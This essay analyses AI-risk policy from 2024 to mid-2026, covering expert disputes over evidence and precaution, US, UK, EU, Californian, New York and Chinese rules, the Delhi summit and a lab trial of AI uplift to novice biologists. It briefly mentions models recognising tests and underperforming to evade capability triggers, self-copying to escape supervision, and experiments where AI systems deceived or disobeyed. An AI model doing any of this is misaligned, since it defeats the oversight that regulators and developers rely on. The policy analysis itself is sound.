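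Most of the list would also fit the California report, so the two positions are close in practice. The two sides disagree more sharply about motives. In 2024, Bommasani and 16 co-authors had asked for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues pointed out that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose, including one at Meta, and they compared calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read the 2024 article carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also weaker than it looks, because an American Cancer Society study had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers by 1954, while no such figures existed for AI catastrophes in 2025. A person who asked for more evidence about AI may well have been sincere.

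Companies might also object to the cost. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are generally much lighter than substantive ones, and that the leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list. This is convincing for registration, where the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork, but less convincing for independent audits of dangerous abilities, which need scarce specialists and would burden small developers most. Companies also fear that what they disclose will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if legislators found the information persuasive, and that a democracy should not need to be protected from it.

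### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better evidence will settle the matter. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread slowly through the economy because organisations had to change how they worked. They expect people to remain in control of AI as it spreads, because a company would not trust an AI system with important decisions until it had done well at lesser ones. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early.

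"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A 10% forecast of nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation today will show whether war will come. The asteroid comparison is useful but imperfect. An asteroid stays the same while astronomers measure it, but developers keep releasing new AI models, and a reassuring finding about one may not hold for the next.

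They favour resilience, which means acting in advance so that society can limit the damage from shocks it did not foresee. They would put the main defences outside the model. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot to write a persuasive email. The model cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords, so a rule requiring it to refuse would either block honest users or fail to stop the criminal. Email filters and secure browsers can catch the attack whoever wrote the message. In biology, the equivalent defences are screening orders for synthetic genetic material and controlling access to dangerous supplies.

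Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups, and call three of them "no regret" policies because they would help however AI develops. These policies protect institutions such as the free press, build expertise in government, and put in place practical measures such as early warning systems and incident reporting. The fourth group includes encouraging developers to release open models, whose weights anyone can download. They admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and want governments to be ready to change course.

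They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences and bans on open models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build these models is already widespread, and that if only a few models existed, a flaw in one could affect every product built on it. They also make the political argument that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that many people reject the belief that AI may soon escape control.

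A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan refined this position in answer to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" government action. They considered an intervention more extraordinary if it acted on harm that nobody had yet demonstrated, burdened people other than the wrongdoers, or bypassed normal democratic procedures. The more of these features it had, the stronger its justification had to be. They placed voluntary pre-release testing low on this scale and said it could give defenders time to prepare. But they thought nonproliferation could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, so governments should concentrate on being ready when the delay ended.

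The weakness of this position is that governments have done little of what it requires. Resilience depends on legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the US government's record on it "underwhelming". A president can restrict a few companies far more quickly than the country can repair the computer systems of its schools, hospitals and power grids. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that government has to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, because AI will not be the last dangerous technology.

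Some people who fear loss of control also favour resilience. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) presents it as more achievable than slowing AI development, which is politically contentious, or solving alignment, which may not be technically possible in time. Resilience is meant partly to keep containment possible however capable a system becomes, and partly to ensure that society can survive the containment measures, since stopping a system might mean shutting down critical infrastructure.

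### When harm cannot be undone

Relying on resilience means assuming that enough of society will survive to recover, and the argument for precaution is about cases where it may not. Governments normally learn from accidents, but they could not learn from one that killed most people or permanently removed human control. By contrast, they can repeal a mistaken rule. This is why Bengio and 24 other scientists, writing in *Science* in 2024, wanted to put the burden of proof on developers.

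Opponents reply that bad regulation can be hard to reverse too. Kapoor and Narayanan fear a permanent expansion of government power over what people can build, publish and research. A strict rule might increase the danger if it left the world dependent on a few models that share a weakness. Precaution also needs a limit, because almost any technology could conceivably lead to disaster.

An example with invented numbers shows where these positions diverge. Suppose a rule imposes a loss of 1 unit on society and halves the probability, p, of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 100 units. The rule lowers the expected loss from the catastrophe from 100p to 50p. That reduction is larger than the 1 unit the rule imposes when p is above 2%. If p is 1%, the reduction is 0.5 units, and if p is 4%, it is 2 units.

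People who agree on p may still disagree about the rule. For those who think the rule would reduce the probability of catastrophe by only a tenth, the break-even point rises to 10%. For those who think the rule would still halve the probability, but that the catastrophe would cost 10,000 units because nobody could undo it, the break-even point falls to 0.02%. Most of the case for precaution depends on this higher estimate of the catastrophe's cost.

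Now suppose that an official does not know p, which is equally likely to be zero or 8% and so averages 4%. At 4% the rule is worth having, and adopting it now gives an expected total cost of 3. But suppose also that a year of research would reveal the true figure, and that no catastrophe can happen during that year. If p turns out to be 8%, the official then adopts the rule and the expected cost is 5. If p is zero, the official does nothing and the cost is zero. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 2.5, so it is better to wait than to adopt the rule now.

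The answer can change if waiting may mean losing the chance to act. For example, a rule about releasing model weights has no effect on weights that people have already downloaded. If the danger is real and the chance to act is gone, the expected loss is 8.

| Choice | Cost if the chance to act is safe | Cost if there is a 50% risk of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt the rule | 4 | 4 |
| Adopt it now | 3 | 3 |
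| Wait a year and learn the true probability | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 3 | 3.5 |

With these numbers, an official who expects good evidence should wait only if the risk of losing the chance to act is below one in three. An official who expects no new evidence gains nothing by waiting. Casper and colleagues in effect warn about this last case, since developers may keep what they learn to themselves. If waiting doesn't risk the chance to act, learning the truth reduces the expected cost from 3 to 2.5, so a disclosure law that produced the evidence would be worth up to half the cost of the rule.

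Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on such a calculation, because nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities and it may be unclear even whether a rule would help or harm. Both objections are serious, but an official who declines to adopt the rule without naming a probability still acts as if the danger were below the break-even point. The calculation at least shows which assumption matters most.

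The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that it do the same for the most severe AI risks. This could give officials a better estimate of the loss from an AI disaster, even if the probability remained in dispute.

### Compromises: triggers and vulnerabilities

An if-then rule lets people who disagree about the future agree on what to do if a particular thing happens. For example, legislators might require a developer to strengthen security and submit to outside testing before releasing a model that enables novices to complete certain laboratory tasks much more often than the internet does. The 25 scientists in *Science* had proposed automatic triggers partly because sceptics would expect them to impose few burdens. People who are more worried can accept such a rule because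 the duty will already be law when a model triggers it. In the toy example, this reduces the risk of losing the chance to act, because legislators finish the slow work of passing a law before the evidence arrives.

Governments already use such rules in fiscal policy and disaster planning, and AI companies' safety frameworks follow the same logic. The idea also has some political support. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists if-then commitments among the practical ways to reduce serious failures.

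The rule works only if tests detect the ability that triggers it. A model that recognises a test and underperforms could stay below the threshold, and the duty would never apply. One protection is to set an alarm at a lower level of ability. Google did this for cyberattacks, and Bommasani and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alarm while still below the level that Google considered critical. Another protection, which several developers chose in 2025, is to act whenever they cannot rule the ability out. This makes them less likely to miss a danger but also covers more harmless models, so the dispute over the burden of proof extends to how the trigger is worded.

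Casper and colleagues defend using training computation as the simpler trigger for process rules, where a mistake means extra paperwork. For a rule that could stop a release, they want careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change over time.

Another compromise is to avoid probabilities as far as possible. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), an article on the OECD's AI policy site, presents a short guide that three researchers wrote with support from Mila, the Montreal AI institute. The guide distinguishes risk, where officials can estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, from uncertainty, where they cannot reliably estimate one or both. For example, officials may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks without knowing how many more attacks will occur across the economy as a result.

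In that situation, the guide's advice is to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and preserve the ability to adapt. A hospital could do this by repairing known flaws in its software, separating patient records from the rest of its network, and practising how to treat people when the computers are down. An inspector can check all three measures today, which isn't possible with a forecast of the next attack. But a health ministry cannot protect everything at once, and deciding whether hospitals or water systems should come first involves at least a rough judgement about how likely an attack on each is.

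These designs are also compatible with stricter rules. Microsoft, which Casper and colleagues had criticised for its silence about Bing Chat, supports both resilience and mandatory rules. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), the company calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and says that recent incidents have made once-hypothetical risks concrete. Microsoft would itself be subject to such testing, though it could bear the cost more easily than a small competitor.

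### Is there a body that can say what experts agree on?

Governments would find it easier to decide when to regulate AI if they knew what AI scientists agreed on. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that many people produce evidence about AI and a few bodies summarise it, but no organisation has a process for scientists to reach a common position on policy questions. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, a conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, create such a process with a standing working group, debates and surveys.

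The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations established in 1988. Its scientists meet repeatedly and reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe their uncertainty on a fixed scale of likelihood. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. Bommasani admits that a search for consensus may play down the worst possibilities, a serious drawback for extreme risks, because scientists agree most easily on expected outcomes they can quantify.

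Bommasani classes the *International AI Safety Report*, the obvious counterexample, as a summary of evidence that can identify existing agreement but does not create it. A few months earlier, in the California report, Bommasani and colleagues had described it more broadly as an "international effort to forge expert consensus". The 2026 edition fits the narrower description better. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were in its writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so people from several sides of this dispute helped to produce a single account of the evidence. But Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor.

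Bommasani's claim that no body exists to document consensus is out of date, since the mandate of the UN's scientific panel on AI includes doing so. Bommasani wrote the paper before the panel existed and doubted in a footnote whether it would survive American opposition. Still, the panel's members need not endorse every point, which falls short of the reasoned agreement Bommasani had in mind.

Narayanan and Kapoor think consensus on the risks is unlikely under any process, because the two camps see the world too differently for evidence to reconcile them. But there is already considerable agreement on some remedies. The California working group, Casper and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor, and the 25 scientists in *Science* all support incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Such agreement has not produced federal law. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan found no concrete federal action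 on transparency, auditing or safe harbours for safety research, although both camps wanted all three.

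## January 2025 to February 2026: national policies diverge

Between January 2025 and February 2026, some government efforts on AI safety weakened while others continued or grew. President Trump ended the only federal duty on American developers to report their models' dangerous abilities, and leaders at two summits gave extreme risk much less attention than they had at Bletchley. But American and British officials kept testing models for abilities that would help with weapons or cyberattacks. Binding duties also took effect in the European Union, and California and New York passed their own laws.

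### Trump changes the aim of American policy

Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on his first day back in office and signed a replacement three days later. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called some existing policies barriers to innovation and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote prosperity and national security. The new order does not discuss whether AI could cause mass harm or respond to Biden's account of that danger.

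The main practical loss was the requirement that developers report to the Commerce Department, and Trump did not replace it. He told three senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy but could keep the rest.

Vice President JD Vance presented this approach to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists four priorities from the speech: making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive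 regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making sure workers gain from AI's growth.

Vance made two arguments against regulation. Strict rules would protect the large companies that could already afford to comply, and they could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Neither argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is, so someone who took the danger seriously could agree with Vance if they thought the rules would do little to reduce it. He was arguing about remedies, although his language invited people to think he was dismissing the risk. He conceded that his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", a remark that Hodges (2025) quoted with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

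### Paris and the British response

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration, which said little about safety. Their refusal is therefore weak evidence that they had given up on safety, though many people took it as proof. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries as signatories, including China, India and France, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. They agreed to widen access to AI, avoid concentrated markets, study its effects on jobs and make it environmentally sustainable. In one short paragraph on trust and safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but the only specific danger they promised to keep working on was to "information integrity". The declaration has nothing on biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

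The Paris statement also omits the shared risk thresholds that governments at Seoul had planned to work out before the Paris summit. On thresholds, the countries that signed the statement retreated from the Seoul plan as much as the two that refused to sign.

Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, wrote that Britain had not signed the declaration because it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners.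 Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

Three days after the summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name would reflect a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

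If Kyle and Hogarth were right, the change was mostly one of presentation. The institute's mission supports them, since Britain had set it up to test frontier models for severe risks. The press release gave examples only of people misusing AI, an important omission that Kyle corrected ten days later. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) cited the first *International AI Safety Report* and said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He said that the full extent of these risks was not yet known, but that Britain must not ignore them and the institute would be critical to dealing with them. He also wanted it to test models from any country, whether or not their developers published the weights.

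Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In July 2025 Twycross still described the government as "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation", but added that any law had to fit a broader global approach and keep burdens on business low. The government had introduced no such bill by the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Britain therefore still relied on developers' goodwill for access to their models, even though it had criticised the Paris declaration as too vague about security. Waiting for a global approach was also unlikely to produce a law soon, given the governments' recent disagreement in Paris.

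### What Washington kept

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer be limited by them. The complaint did not fit the institute well, because it had never had the power to compel developers to do anything.

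CAISI's duties are closer to the old institute's than Lutnick's language suggests. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for abilities that may threaten national security. The US Department of Commerce told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its new duties are to compare American systems with those of rival countries, look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in foreign models, and argue abroad against regulation that the administration considers burdensome. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

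Lutnick's examples do not include loss of control, possibly because of the word "demonstrable". Uplift trials can measure how much a model helps with a weapon, while the case for loss of control depends more on inference about future systems. But testers can also measure some of the abilities a model would need to escape supervision, such as copying itself. Biden's order had named the evasion of human control as one of its three main dangers, so the American government had, at least on paper, narrowed its definition of the problem.

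The White House published its main policy statement, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July. Most of the plan is about building faster, with fewer regulations, more data centres and more exports, but it also warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Under the plan, CAISI was to work with developers to test frontier models for these dangers, and federal agencies were to recruit leading AI researchers.

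The White House argued that because American companies are ahead, the dangers in their models show what the country's adversaries will soon have. This is a reason to test models even for a government that opposes regulation. If CAISI finds that an American model can plan an attack on a power grid, defence officials learn something about the attacks they may face in a year, however good the American developer's safeguards are.

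The section on biosecurity went further than voluntary cooperation. Someone who had used AI to design a pathogen would still need to obtain its genetic material, which commercial suppliers make to order. The White House wanted every institution that receives federal research funding to use suppliers that screen the ordered sequences and verify their customers' identities. It also wanted this requirement enforced, because the existing system relied on institutions' own assurances. Suppliers would share data, which could prevent a suspicious customer rejected by one company from ordering from another. But a buyer with no federal funding could still use a supplier that does no screening. Even so, screening is a good example of the defences outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it works whether or not the attacker used AI.

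In the plan, the White House also acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" (CNAS, 2025, the text with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security). It proposed a programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, to make systems easier to interpret and control. The stated purpose was to make AI predictable enough for defence and other work where lives are at stake. Such research could also help prevent a loss of control, although the White House did not give this as a reason.

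The White House also encouraged developers to publish their models' weights, and considered the choice "fundamentally up to the developer". So even if CAISI found in testing that a model gave substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer could still legally put the weights online for anyone to download.

Outside specialists mostly welcomed the security sections. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, praised the part on frontier testing but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. Caleb Withers of CNAS noted that the institute's survival had been uncertain and hoped developers would now work with it more confidently. Janet Egan, also at CNAS, thought protecting model weights from theft might eventually require mandatory rules. In *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the law firm Steptoe found the security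 provisions broad enough to affect the whole AI industry.

Much of the confusion about 2025 arose because "safety" had come to cover both mass harm from weapons, cyberattacks or uncontrolled systems and harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Britain dropped bias from the topics its institute studied, and the White House told the national standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* pointed out that the guide had not specifically mentioned misinformation. People who cared most about discrimination had good reason to say that these bodies had abandoned safety. For extreme risks, the more serious loss in the United States was that the government could no longer compel anyone to report them.

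### The European Union's rules take effect

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before the mood changed, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Act's preamble repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control" and also mentions weapons, offensive cyber abilities and models that copy themselves. Developers of models with systemic risk therefore have to consider loss of control as well as misuse.

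The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold that it considers equally capable. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks they pose to the EU, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

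These duties are short and general, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they are obeying the Act, while those that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way.

The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Each company writes a safety framework, decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before release. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it or hold the model back. As at Seoul, companies propose their own thresholds, but the AI Office now receives their reasoning and can challenge it.

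OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Most of these American companies signed while their government was denouncing onerous regulation. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

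The duties began before the Commission could enforce them. The Act gave it that power only from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, run its own tests on a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

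In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing another part of the Act, the rules for AI in high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The proposal kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, so Europe's powers over the most capable models were still due to begin then. Reports of a European retreat often fail to distinguish between the two sets of rules.

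### State laws, and an order to stop them

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law mostly requires disclosure, as his working group had recommended. It applies most fully to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models that they use only inside the company. This last duty matters for loss of control because a dangerous system might cause harm while running in its developer's data centre, before any customer has used it.

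SB 53 makes a large developer's own promises enforceable. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer fails to follow its published framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law doesn't let the state block a model, and it doesn't require an independent audit. A developer could promise as little as possible, but its framework would be public, so customers, journalists and legislators could compare it with those of its competitors.

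New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It is stricter than SB 53 mainly in requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

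| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Frontier developers (models above 10²⁶ operations) with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new frontier model | Publish a safety framework |
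| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

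A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could owe the European Union €600 million in fines. A Californian penalty of $1 million would be trivial for the same company, so SB 53 depends much more on companies' fear of bad publicity and of lawsuits in which their own statements could be used against them.

Trump tried to stop such laws before New York had finished enacting its own. In July the White House had wanted to keep federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, but had also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". On 11 December Trump took a harder line and signed an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that fifty sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for new companies, that some states were forcing developers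 to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws unlawfully regulated business beyond the state's borders.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump's order relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a list of onerous state AI laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to some of their remaining federal broadband funding. Agencies were to consider whether they could make other grants conditional on a state agreeing not to enforce its AI laws. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state rules, and two presidential advisers would draft a bill for Congress to set a broader national standard that would also override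 conflicting state laws.

None of the three reasons deals with extreme risk. The only law Trump named was Colorado's, which concerns discrimination by algorithms. But the order could also reach SB 53, because it directed the Commerce Secretary to look for laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that may violate the Constitution. The proposed federal bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI. Trump left room for other exemptions but did not include one for laws against catastrophic harm.

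The complaint about fifty different systems is weak against these two laws, though it has some force in general. Hochul had deliberately moved New York's bill towards California's, and a developer could write one safety framework for both states and report every incident within the shorter deadline. The stronger argument for federal regulation is that the dangers are national or global, so Congress is the natural place to deal with them. But Congress had passed no equivalent law, and the order did not guarantee a federal disclosure standard. If the lawsuits had succeeded before such a standard existed, the public would for a time have had less information about frontier models than before. The order changed little in the short run. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

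### China's two frameworks

China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. Both governments want to spread AI quickly, but they disagree about who should set the rules. China wants the United Nations to have a central role. The White House complained that the efforts of several bodies, including the UN, had too often favoured burdensome regulation or come under the influence of Chinese companies, and it wanted American diplomats to resist both. The Chinese plan is a diplomatic document, and its safety proposals are general: regular risk assessment, shared information about threats, an emergency response system and measures against misuse.

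The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies issued that September, is much more specific about extreme risk. It describes how a model's knowledge could help extremists obtain nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons and so defeat the existing controls on them. It also says that future systems could become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. Preventing loss of control is one of its principles, and it recommends that people remain able to intervene in important decisions.

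China's framework was more explicit about loss of control than anything in the American plan. But it is guidance, so it does not show that China regulated the danger more strictly. It has no equivalent of the European fine or of California's power to penalise a company that breaks its own safety commitments. China's binding AI rules deal mainly with matters such as content, labelling and the registration of public services. The framework is good evidence that Chinese officials accept loss of control as possible, but it gives little indication of what they would require developers to do about it.

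### New Delhi

In February 2026, India hosted the fourth summit in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). This time the United States and Britain signed the New Delhi Declaration. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counted 88 countries and international organisations as signatories, including China and the European Union. The total later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union had signed.

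The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), reproduced by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, is organised around sharing the benefits of AI. One of its seven "pillars" is about secure and trusted AI, and the others include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills, according to MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology. On security, the signatories wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" (Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*). They also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow innovation.

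The Bletchley signatories had warned of catastrophic harm and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The security passage from New Delhi gives little indication of what had worried countries at the earlier summits. The countries gave up a joint description of the danger while the scientific evidence for parts of it was growing. They did not give up any protection, because the Bletchley text had imposed no specific obligations either.

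More governments could sign partly because the text required so little of them. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the American signature as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while it continues to oppose formal global governance. Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its rejection of the Paris declaration a year earlier for failing to address hard questions about national security. The main security commitment in the new declaration was to understand the subject better. British ministers may have decided that a broad agreement that included the United States and China was worth having, but their objection in Paris cannot have been a firm condition for signing.

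India's aims for its summit also differed from Britain's in 2023. A country with a large population and few frontier developers may see missing out on the technology as the more immediate danger, and it can hold a summit about access without denying that AI might help to start an epidemic. Many of the same governments had already chosen the UN as the forum for the science. In Paris, the signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's scientific panel and to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The New Delhi declaration mentions neither. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) describes this omission as a sign that the summits and the UN process could develop separately. The first Dialogue was still due to take place in Geneva.

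## What government testers and scientific panels had established by July 2026

The evidence about extreme risks improved considerably but unevenly in the first half of 2026. The evidence that AI could help attackers break into computers became much stronger. In biology, the largest laboratory trial so far found that AI helped novices less than most experts had predicted. Researchers also reported more experiments in which AI systems deceived people or disobeyed instructions, though it remained unclear how much those results mattered outside the laboratory.

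### Biology: 153 novices in a laboratory

Growing cells and assembling DNA take manual skill, so a written test cannot show whether a chatbot's advice would get a beginner through the work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an early practical pilot run by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Employees with no laboratory experience had to put a supplied piece of DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, get the bacteria to make a small protein from it, and have the result confirmed by mass spectrometry. The pilot had at most ten participants, too few to support firm conclusions.

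*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally catch dangerous requests. Participants received safety training but had to find their own experimental methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a substitute. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced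 them.

The researchers decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people finished the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

This does not show that AI is useless to a beginner, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had chosen the number of participants on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. They calculate that, at the success rate they actually saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The margin of error on the main result runs from the AI group succeeding at about a quarter of the internet group's rate to succeeding at 2.6 times that rate.

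The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. Among people who attended nearly every session the figures were 80% and 63%, which met the standard. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result of the analysis they had planned in advance.

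Records of how participants used the models help explain why the effect was small. Participants mostly needed step-by-step instructions to grow cells, and the models supplied them. When participants were assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded a photo of their work to ask what had gone wrong.

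A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker might also have more than eight weeks, more practice with AI and a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

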